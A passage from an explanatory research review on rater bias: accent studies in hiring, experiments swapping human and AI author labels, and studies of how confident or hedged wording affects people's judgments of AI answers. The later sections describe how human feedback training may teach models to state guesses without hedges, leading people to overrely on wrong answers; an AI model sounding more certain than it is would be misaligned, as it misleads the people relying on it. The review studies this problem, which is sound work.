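- Multicultural London English, a newer accent that began among young working-class Londoners of different ethnicities.

Each participant heard ten 20-second answers, each with a different man and a different script, but across the sample every script occurred in all five accents. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 10 on questions such as how good it was, whether it showed expert knowledge and how likely the candidate was to succeed as a lawyer.

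The differences between accents were much smaller than when people had rated the accents' names alone, and they depended on the listener's age. People over 40 rated Estuary English and Multicultural London English significantly lower than the other three accents, but younger people did not. Researchers had found a similar age pattern in 2007, so Levon and colleagues think people adopt the established ranking as they get older and enter the workforce. If so, the bias won't disappear as today's young listeners age.

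Each man spoke only in his own accent, so, as in Soukup's experiment, dislike of a voice could be mistaken for dislike of an accent. The difference between older and younger listeners makes this less likely here, because both groups heard the same men and dull recordings should have put off both.

Some questions called for technical knowledge of the law, and others were about general professional skills. Listeners rated the technical answers higher in every accent. But older listeners in the south of England, and to a lesser extent in the Midlands, still rated the two southern working-class accents lower when the answer was technical. This bias was especially common among those of a higher social class.

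Most members of the public can't tell whether an answer about law is right, so they probably took technical content as another sign of competence. That raised every speaker's score but gave listeners no way to check who deserved it.

Listeners who said they cared about not appearing prejudiced rated all the candidates higher. Among older listeners in the south and the Midlands, only those who cared little about this marked the working-class accents down. The others may have judged the answers more fairly, or they may have had the same reaction and kept it out of their scores. Ratings alone don't show which happened, and the same was true in the experiments with faces.

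The published analysis, *Accent bias and perceptions of professional competence in England* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), covers only the 848 listeners in England. It again reports a bias against southern working-class accents, and the bias varies with the listener's age and the content of the answer.

### Lawyers judging legal answers

A recruiter who prefers one accent will not necessarily hire the wrong person. Sharma, Levon and colleagues, in *Methods for the study of accent bias and access to elite professions*, set out three possibilities. The recruiter might like an accent but still score the answers on their merits. The accent might raise or lower every score by the same amount. Or it might matter only for answers of a certain quality, so that recruiters excuse a weak answer in a prestigious accent but not in another.

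Telling these apart requires answers of known quality. The team worked with senior lawyers to write a better and a worse answer to each of ten questions. Forty lawyers then rated the written texts and consistently preferred the better answers. The differences were subtle so that participants could not hide a bias by giving every working-class speaker a high score.

Sixty-one lawyers and graduate recruiters from large firms then rated the recorded versions. They scored the better answers higher whatever the accent, and their ratings closely matched lawyers' earlier ratings of the written texts. They showed no significant preference for Received Pronunciation or General Northern English when judging expertise. Their age, region and years in the profession made no difference. The raters found speakers of Received Pronunciation slightly less likeable.

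This result is encouraging, but a test with 61 people can miss a modest bias. Averages can also hide a few strongly biased individuals. The lowest single ratings of good answers went to speakers of Estuary English and Multicultural London English, the same two accents that older members of the public had marked down. In a real firm, one such rating from an interviewer could end an application.

The setting probably helped as well, because the lawyers knew they were in an exercise about assessing candidates. Levon and colleagues suggest that professionalism and diversity training made them more careful. The exercise also left out small talk, later promotion decisions and everything else that happens around an interview.

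The comparison with the public doesn't isolate the effect of expertise either. The lawyers knew the law, but they also heard answers that differed in quality, whereas the public heard only one version of each answer. When answers differ in quality, raters can base their scores on something besides the voice. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to play both the better and worse answers to people without legal training.

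Another experiment from the project suggests how the content of an answer can counteract the effect of the speaker's accent. Levon, Sharma and Ye (2022), in *Dynamic Sociolinguistic Processing*, had listeners move a slider to rate a candidate's competence while he spoke in either Received Pronunciation or Multicultural London English. Some listeners revised their first impression early in the answer, while others did so late or hardly at all, depending on their age and the speaker's accent. The researchers describe this as updating a prior belief as evidence arrives, as in the invented example of the "expert" and the "novice." A listener who revises late needs a longer answer to reach a fair score.

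### How large the effect is across studies

*Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 139 results from 4,576 people and found that raters considered candidates with a standard accent more hireable, by d = 0.47 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings). *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same figure, 0.46. The two analyses cover much of the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

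If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means a candidate with a standard accent would outscore an equally good candidate with a nonstandard one about 63% of the time, instead of 50%.

The bias varies a good deal around that average. Spence and colleagues found that it was stronger against foreign accents than regional ones, against women than men, and in jobs that require a lot of communication. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers report no prejudice between regional accents such as American and British English. That doesn't contradict the results from Britain, where the accents that listeners rated lower signal social class.

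Both teams examined whether the effort of understanding nonstandard speakers caused the bias. If it did, the bias should be larger in studies where those speakers were harder to understand, but neither team found a significant relationship. Maindidze and colleagues found that the strength of raters' stereotypes of the speakers as less competent did predict the bias, and Spence and colleagues found that it varied with the speakers' perceived social status.

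This favors stereotyping over fluency as an explanation, but not conclusively. Comparisons between studies are imprecise because the studies also differ in their speakers, jobs and raters. Judging someone less competent is also close to judging them less hireable, so the two ratings are partly linked by definition.

The effort of understanding a speaker can affect judgments of competence even when accent plays no part. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* reports that raters found candidates less hireable when the sound and picture were poor (6.33 against 6.91, d = 0.44). In the second experiment, explicitly warning raters about this bias did not prevent it. Effort may also interact with beliefs about accents. In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026) reanalyzed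 ratings from 192 listeners and found that the link between ease of understanding and employability depended on what the listener believed about people with accents.

### Whether expertise protects a judgment

The lawyers' results suggest that experts can ignore an accent, but a meta-analysis of recruitment studies found no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than other people. Schulte and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 3,615 participants, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024). The analysis also found that raters who had a nonstandard dialect or accent themselves were no fairer to applicants who had one.

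These findings may be compatible if professional experience protects a judgment against accent bias only when it lets the rater check the content. A human resources professional is experienced at interviewing but may be unable to tell a good legal answer from a slightly worse one. The lawyers could tell, and the answers they were given did differ in quality. No study here compared the two kinds of expertise directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

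From their trivia experiments, Lev-Ari and Keysar reported that knowing the answer did not protect listeners from the effect of an accent. But their listeners said they knew the answer for only 6.1% of the statements. That is about 77 judgments spread over three kinds of accent, too few to show whether knowledge helps.

If the hypothesis also holds for AI outputs, a programmer who can run a chatbot's code will rate it with less bias than someone without legal training will rate its legal advice.

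## Experiments that change only the stated author of a text

Changing the identity label on a text leaves its words unchanged, so label experiments can isolate the effect of a belief about the author more cleanly than most accent experiments. Many label experiments also use real AI outputs, so applying their results to people who rate chatbots requires less extrapolation.

### One story in thirty styles

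For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty versions of a story from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same story about a quarrel on a bus in ninety-nine styles. The thirty included a sonnet, a Cockney version and science fiction. They gave GPT-4 Queneau's plainest version and had it rewrite the story in each of the thirty styles.

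The researchers recruited 556 people online and assigned them at random to one of three conditions. Each person compared five pairs of texts, with one text in each pair by Queneau and the other by GPT-4, and chose the text that better matched the named style.

| Condition | People | What readers saw | Chose the AI text | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 186 | "A" and "B" | 55.3% | 0.21 |
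| True labels | 185 | The real author of each text | 47.8% | −0.09 |
| Swapped labels | 185 | Queneau's label on GPT-4's text, and the reverse | 61.5% | 0.47 |

True labels alone could not show whether readers turned down an AI text because they disliked the text or its label. Comparing true labels with no labels is better, but adding labels can also change how people read. Readers in the blind condition took about 116 seconds to decide, while the others took about 90. Swapping the labels solves this problem because readers in the second and third conditions saw the same two texts and the same two labels. Any difference between these groups, apart from chance, must come from which label was on which text.

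Log-odds are the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, on which quality and identity effects add up. Let q be the advantage of the AI texts in the readers' eyes when labels play no part, and let h be the advantage a text gains when it has the human label and its rival has the AI label. True labels work against the AI text and swapped labels work for it:

q − h = −0.09

q + h = 0.47

The average of the two results is q = 0.19, and half their difference is h = 0.28. The blind condition is a check because the calculation doesn't use it. Its result should equal q, and 0.21 is close.

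A label effect of 0.28 means that readers choosing between two equally good texts would pick the one labeled as human-written about 57% of the time. On these estimates, the label slightly outweighed the difference in quality, but the two effects may be the same size, because the 95% confidence interval for the 47.8% figure (44.6% to 51.0%) includes an even split. Either way, the label was strong enough to cancel readers' preference for GPT-4's texts, so a researcher who had used only true labels would have concluded that readers liked the two authors about equally.

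The wording of the labels complicates this result. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The first names a published author and a translator, so readers may have been deferring to literature rather than to humans in general. "Generated" also sounds less like craft than "written". Haverals and Martin found a similar effect with two fairer pairs of labels, including plain "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested those pairs only on AI models. Most of the human readers had never heard of the book, and excluding those who had did not change the result, so Queneau's fame is a less likely explanation. However, readers who didn't recognize his name could still have guessed from the mention of a translator that he was a serious writer.

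The same problem affects other research on literature. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which people rated ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT. One group read that a named poet had written each poem, and another read that an AI program had. The paper points out that the human label both claimed human authorship and named a known poet.

One of the thirty styles, the lipogram, had a rule that readers could check. The text had to leave out a chosen letter, in this case "e", but GPT-4 used it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 readers still chose GPT-4's version. Only 6 of 33 chose it when it appeared under Queneau's name, so the human label seemed to make it less popular. Haverals and Martin suggest that readers applied the rule regardless of the label. That would fit the idea that identity affects ratings less when raters can verify the answer. But with about 30 readers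 in each group, a gap this large could still be due to chance, and the results for the other styles also varied a lot.

### Stories without a famous author

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, avoided the problem of prestige by inventing an obscure human author. They had Claude write two stories of about 200 words each, and 254 people read one story apiece. Some saw the line "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some saw Claude named as the author, and the rest saw no author line.

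Readers rated creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend the story, each from 1 to 7. The combined rating averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 0.2-point gap between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the results are consistent with a modest penalty for the AI label or with none.

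The labels greatly changed how long readers thought the author had spent on the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, which fits earlier research showing that people take effort as a sign of quality. Enjoying a story could also lead readers to assume that it took longer to write.

So a label can greatly change how readers think a text was written but barely change their average rating of it. This may be partly because readers disagree about AI. People with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when they thought a human had written it, while people with a high opinion showed no such preference. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide quite different reactions among raters, and a developer who hires AI enthusiasts may get different scores from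 one who hires skeptics.

### Medical advice

A label should matter more for medical advice than for a story, because readers can trust their own enjoyment of a story but most can't tell whether medical advice is right. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested the effect of such labels in two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had corrected them, but the researchers told participants that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or both together.

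In the first experiment, people who believed a physician had written the advice rated it more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than people who believed an AI had written it. The second experiment, with a sample representative of the British population, gave similar results. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI had been involved. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means that advice labeled as a physician's would outscore the same advice labeled as an AI's about 58% of the time. That is close to the 57% in the Queneau experiment, and an effect of this size is also within the margin of error for the short stories.

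The label changed how reliable people found the advice, but not how easy they found it to understand. So participants weren't simply marking everything down when they saw "AI". The result also helps to rule out processing fluency, or how easy the text felt to read, as the reason the reliability ratings changed.

Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly written the advice. Among those told the advice came from a physician, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those told it came from an AI, a difference that was not significant. Saving a link shows curiosity more than trust, but the result suggests that a lower rating doesn't always lead to different behavior.

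Preferring a doctor's word is sensible for a patient, but it still distorts a rating of the advice itself.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, compared the effect of the authorship label with the effect of the text. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and answer, with a true or false statement of who wrote the answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 5.

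| Rating | ChatGPT's answer, labeled "physician" | ChatGPT's answer, labeled "chatbot" | Physician's answer, labeled "physician" | Physician's answer, labeled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labeling an answer as a physician's raised its ratings by about 0.2 points for quality, 0.4 for trust and 0.3 for empathy. Replacing the physician's text with ChatGPT's raised all three ratings by between 0.8 and 1.0 points. The physicians had written their answers for a public forum, and people who didn't know the source judged them much more hurried than ChatGPT's.

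The label mattered at least as much as the text in the Queneau experiment, but much less here. The labels were probably about equally powerful, but the gap in quality between the texts was small for the literary passages and large for the medical answers. A label is most likely to change which output raters prefer when the outputs are close in quality.

Ruben and colleagues began with 2,484 people and kept only those who passed several checks, including correctly naming the supposed author. The final sample contains 978 people who saw the physician label and 476 who saw the chatbot label. If the researchers assigned the labels evenly, people who saw the chatbot label must have failed the checks far more often. Those who remained might then differ from those who failed in ways that affect their ratings.

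*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information ...* (2025) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. Trust in health information averaged 3.80 when the text was labeled as human and 3.67 when it was labeled as AI. By actual source, trust averaged 3.85 for AI text and 3.62 for human text. In both experiments, readers most trusted AI text that they believed a human had written.

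### Emotional support and personal advice

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), who are unconnected with the earlier research on lecturers' faces, ran nine experiments with 6,282 people. According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication ...*, participants found identical AI-generated replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. When participants could choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a delayed one from a person, many were willing to wait much longer for the person.

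Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, expected a similar result for relationship advice but found a smaller effect. They used 50 pieces of advice from people and 50 from GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers thought they sounded human. In the first experiment, 641 people each rated five pieces. The AI label lowered the average quality rating slightly, by 0.12 points for the human texts and 0.22 for GPT-4's, but the effect did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

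The researchers excluded almost a third of the participants because they had failed to recall what the instructions said about the author. For the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a robot or people. Among 500 new participants, the AI label now lowered the quality rating from 3.91 to 3.60 (d = 0.26). GPT-4's advice still scored higher than the human advice whichever label it carried.

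The more visible label may have had a larger effect because more participants noticed it. But a robot on every page, like the photographs of speakers, also suggests what the researchers are studying, and participants may have responded to that. The purpose was harder to guess here than in the Queneau experiment, because each participant saw only one kind of label rather than both side by side.

The AI label also lowered ratings of emotional empathy in the second experiment, from 3.41 to 3.08. For this rating, participants judged whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. Someone who believes an AI wrote the advice can reasonably answer no, because the question is about the author as well as the text. Rating instructions can therefore create an identity effect even when raters aren't prejudiced. Asking whether the advice acknowledges the person's feelings would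 keep the question on the text.

Most of these researchers excluded participants who couldn't recall the label. They dropped 14% of participants in the short-fiction experiment, 9% in the second medical one, and a third in the relationship study. The published effects are therefore for people who noticed the label. The average effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, where many people scroll past such labels.

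### Bad arguments under a human name

Like a prestigious accent, a label might lead raters to excuse a weak answer without raising the score of a good one. *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with labels on news comments.

In one experiment, 505 people each rated how logical 32 comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either one of four author labels, which stayed the same for every comment, or no label. People had written all the comments with help from AI, regardless of the label.

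| Label | Average logic rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8, with little difference between labels. A human label mainly stopped people from marking down the bad arguments. If it had made them more generous in general, ratings of sound comments should have risen too, since the scale left room for that. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished in roughly 25 minutes rather than 28. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that they relied more on the label and examined the arguments less.

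The gap of 0.8 points is far larger than the effects in the advice experiments, and nobody has yet repeated this result with other texts. If it holds up, giving two models' outputs the same label would not remove the effect from a comparison between them, because a label that leads raters to overlook mistakes helps the worse model more.

The mixed labels also help to explain why the medical results differ from those for news comments. Reis and colleagues found that adding a physician to the AI label did not raise ratings, while readers of news comments treated a human with AI assistance just like a human. The combined label in the medical experiments described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised, which is closer to "AI with human assistance". Participants in Nahar's experiment took that phrase to mean that the ideas came from the AI. Perhaps readers judge a text more by who they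 think supplied the ideas than by who revised it.

### Penalty for AI or credit for humans

Lower ratings for texts labeled AI than for texts labeled human could mean that people mark AI down or that they give humans extra credit. Comparing both with unlabeled texts should show which, but the results conflict. For relationship advice, unlabeled texts scored almost as well as those labeled human, which suggests a penalty for AI. For fallacies in news comments, unlabeled texts scored about the same as those labeled AI, which suggests extra credit for humans. In the short-fiction experiment, unlabeled stories scored lowest, though not significantly.

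Readers who see no label still guess who wrote the text, and their guesses probably depend on the kind of text and on how much AI writing they have seen lately. An unlabeled group is therefore an unreliable baseline. Swapping the labels on the same text gives a clearer estimate of how differently they affect ratings.

Labeling a text as AI-written doesn't always lower its ratings. Haverals and Martin cite research by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's. They contrast such objective forecasting tasks with matters of taste. HSE's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment with general questions on topics from politics to programming. People leaned toward the AI answers when they didn't know the source, and their preferences shifted once they were told.

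Labels also seem to matter less when researchers measure whether a text changes people's minds. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* reports on an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policy proposals. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. This effect did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI, messages labeled as written by a human expert, and messages with no label.

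### Describing the AI beforehand

The labels so far named an author, but a developer can also tell people something about an AI before they use it, which might affect how they respond to everything it says. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their ...*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults read about a new model before debating with it. Half read about "DiscoveryAI", described as a triumph of American innovation. The other half read the same description of "ZhengheAI", with "Chinese" in place of "American". Both groups then talked to GPT-4o, which argued against each person's view.

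After three rounds, people had moved about 10 points toward the AI's position on a scale of 100. The supposed nationality did not significantly affect this shift. The test could rule out effects larger than d = 0.28, so it could have missed an effect slightly smaller than those in the medical experiments.

The description did affect trust. Before the conversation, people rated the "Chinese" model lower on humanlike qualities such as caring about its users (d = 0.26), but no lower on competence. After the conversation, the two groups did not differ significantly in how objective they thought the model had been. The researchers asked different questions before and after, so the data can't show whether talking to the model weakened the first impression.

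Other research suggests that national origin does matter when people choose which AI to use. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI. Cheng (2026) told participants that the same model came from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. From this and two related studies, Cheng concludes that people judge an AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust* links Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT to national identity, but these users also know how well each product works, so their trust is weaker evidence of the label's effect.

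These findings are compatible with Liu's, since people may be reluctant to use or praise a rival country's AI and still find its arguments convincing. The reluctance is the greater concern for someone collecting ratings, because a rating records approval.

All of this concerns a model's national origin. Describing a model as brilliant or error-prone would bear more directly on quality, and people might then look for evidence that fits the description. An experiment on national origin can't show how strong that effect would be.

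### Model names

When raters of AI outputs see a label, it is most likely a brand name such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A rater who has read that one model is the best at coding may rate its code more favorably. Chatbot Arena hides the names until after the vote so that they don't influence it.

How much brand names matter to people is unknown. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students of digital circuits compared answers from the three brands with the real names in view. They also chose which two models to compare, based partly on familiarity and personal preference. The researchers set it up this way to copy how students really use AI. But nobody saw an answer under the wrong name, so if students preferred one brand, its answers may simply have been better.

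*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the three names, but the raters were AI models. A search for a similar experiment with human raters found none.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Half the raters would see each pair of answers with the true names and half with the names swapped, and the arithmetic from the Queneau experiment would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the answer. The result might differ considerably from the 57% for a human label. Both names would belong to AIs, so a general dislike of machine writing would cancel out, leaving only raters' beliefs about how one company's model compares with another's. Those beliefs change with each new release, so an estimate from one year might not hold in the next.

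## Experiments that change how confident an answer sounds

Blinding can't hide an answer's tone, and if raters favor confident answers, the chat model can learn to sound confident. To test whether raters have this preference, researchers have to make an answer sound more or less sure while changing its content as little as possible.

### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues applied research on attitudes to speech to the evaluation of AI models. They cited Lev-Ari and Keysar's trivia experiment and research on British accents, and suspected that a chatbot's statements would also seem truer if it sounded confident or educated.

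In one experiment, researchers gave five models requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, along with an instruction that the raters never saw. One version told the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told it to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of raters scored the 1,500 answers for quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded.

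The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. In the table, an inconsistency is a mistake about something in the request, such as the article the model had to summarize.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
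| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, but the raters reported them in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. The raters reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers.

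Raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few probably did so thoroughly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

The content changed along with the tone, so this was not a true matched-guise experiment. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about the drink and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

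The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the error comparison, so the remaining cautious answers may have come from easier requests. They report that including the refusals doesn't significantly change their conclusions.

The reference is also open to doubt. The researchers knew what they expected to find and could see the tone of each answer. If they checked assertive answers more suspiciously, they would have found more errors in them. The counts are also small. The percentages imply that the researchers found factual errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

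But the main result doesn't depend on assertive answers containing more errors. If both kinds had contained the same number, raters who ignored tone would have reported about as many in each.

People also gave higher quality scores to answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) and to more complex answers (0.53). These figures probably overstate the effect of tone, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a persuasive answer is usually a good one. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, we also can't tell from the correlation whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or quality makes it seem more assertive.

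The average scores for each instruction are better evidence. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than those with no extra instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. The drop for cautious answers was more noticeable than the gain for assertive ones, but the cautious answers were also less informative.

### The same errors in three tones

Researchers can separate tone from content by planting errors and then changing only the words that express certainty. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short description. An AI model explained its reasoning step by step and then judged whether the behavior was acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered the others by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

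Each explanation then received one of three tones at random. The hedged version used words like "might" and "perhaps", the confident version used words like "definitely" and "obvious", and the neutral version kept the original wording. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they would trust the system.

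| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording reduced the number of errors people reported, and the overall effect of tone was statistically significant. Tone did not significantly change agreement or trust.

Rewording an answer can change its claim, but here that change should have had the opposite effect. If a man in a picture is not stealing, "he is definitely stealing" is a worse mistake than "he might be stealing", so people judging only the content should have objected to the confident version at least as often.

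The percentages in the table seem to include the intact explanations, where 15.5% of people reported an error that wasn't there. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. A developer who counts reported errors would still judge the confident model too favorably.

Tone had its largest effect when an answer left out a step. People caught only 39% of these omissions, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. This fits the expectation that identity affects ratings more when answers are harder to check.

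A better-controlled experiment therefore supports Hosking's result on missed errors, though the effect is smaller. Confident wording reduced error reports by about a fifth compared with hedged wording, whereas the reduction in Hosking's study was more than two thirds. The two experiments also used different tasks, and Hosking's hidden instructions changed far more than a few words of the answers.

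The effect on overall approval is less certain. Assertive answers received slightly higher quality ratings in 2023, but confident explanations did not increase agreement or trust. Moral judgments may be a poor test of this effect because people often have their own opinion of the behavior and can agree or disagree without relying on the explanation.

The explanations came from GPT-4V, an older model, but newer models also tend to use confident wording. Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, about 35% to 50% of the explanations contained emphatic wording, and 24% to 48% contained hedges. Some prompts asked the models to state how certain they were, so the proportions in ordinary conversations may differ.

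Another recent experiment shows how easily the effect of confidence can be confused with that of good writing. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models repeatedly rewrote texts about artificial sweeteners. Hedged language became more assertive, and readers found the final version more credible than the original. But they also preferred the rewritten version of a text that had been assertive from the start. The models may have made both texts easier to read, so processing fluency could explain the result just as well as confidence does.

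### Disliking hedges and liking certainty

Raters could favor confident answers because they dislike hedges, because they like emphatic certainty, or both. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both preferences in four public datasets of chosen and rejected texts used to train a reward model.

Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic wording such as "I'm certain" was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, plain texts did best. Hedged texts were 9% less likely to be chosen than plain texts and 8% less likely than emphatic ones, while plain texts were chosen 9% more often than emphatic ones. The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty.

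The difference matters when a model is trained on the ratings. If raters penalize hedges, the model gets more reward for changing "I think it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott", but no extra reward for adding "definitely". If raters reward emphatic wording, the model also learns to add "definitely" to answers that had no hedge.

They also need different remedies. Deleting emphatic words before raters see an answer would remove the reward for emphasis, but it wouldn't correct a model that has learned to state its guesses without hedging. Counting emphatic words wouldn't detect that problem.

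Guesses stated without a hedge can mislead because readers take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's answer. People relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and almost as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this research to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and finds that people rely too much on confident answers in every language.

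The researchers also compared models before and after training on human feedback. The trained versions used emphatic wording more often than hedges, while the earlier versions did the opposite. Training may have had this effect even if raters don't favor emphatic wording overall, because most of the prompts asked the models to state how certain they were. A model that complied had to choose between a hedge and an emphatic phrase, and raters preferred emphatic texts to hedged ones. A reward model trained on the same data also scored hedged openings lowest.

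Still, the preference data don't prove that raters were biased. Nobody had matched the texts for content, so the hedged ones may have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. The preference was also slight, since raters still chose 47% of the texts that contained a hedge.

The evidence is better controlled for AI reviewers than for people. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), adding hedges to confidently written research papers lowered the scores three AI models gave them, and so did adding emphatic words to hedged papers. None of the studies here ran a similar experiment with human raters and pairs of answers from current chatbots. Such an experiment would show whether the pattern in the older preference data reflects a dislike of the wording itself.

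### When a hedge is information

People are right to trust a model's hedged answers less if it hedges mainly when it is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to find it among 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI picked. In these recordings, the AI picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

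The 210 participants took the person's side and decided whether to accept each move or do something else, such as asking the AI to verify it. The moves were the same for everyone, but the researchers varied what participants saw:

- the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction
- the original message plus a precise description of the chosen piece
- the description, with a hedge added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones
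- the description, with a hedge added whenever the AI's own uncertainty was high
- the original message plus a view of the board

The researchers had measured the AI's uncertainty by separately asking it how likely each piece was to be the intended one. The last column of the table combines the two acceptance rates to show how often a participant would decide correctly, accepting right moves and not accepting wrong ones, if 36% of moves were right.

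| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| View of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Well-placed hedges helped participants about as much as seeing the board. For the wrong moves that received a hedge, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. Acceptance of right moves, none of which had a hedge, did not change significantly.

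Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty gave no such benefit, even though they used the same wording. When these hedges accompanied right moves, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%, but the 49% figure comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers report it descriptively, not as a tested result. On wrong moves, these hedges reduced acceptance from 57% to 41%, but this difference was not significant.

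These hedges carried very little information. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. A participant who knew these figures should have lowered their estimate of the chance that a hedged move was right only from 36% to 31%. How much a rater should mark down an answer for hedging depends on figures like these, which raters almost never have.

People can learn how informative a model's hedges are if they get feedback. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people answered 50 questions about capitals with an AI's help and found out after each one whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

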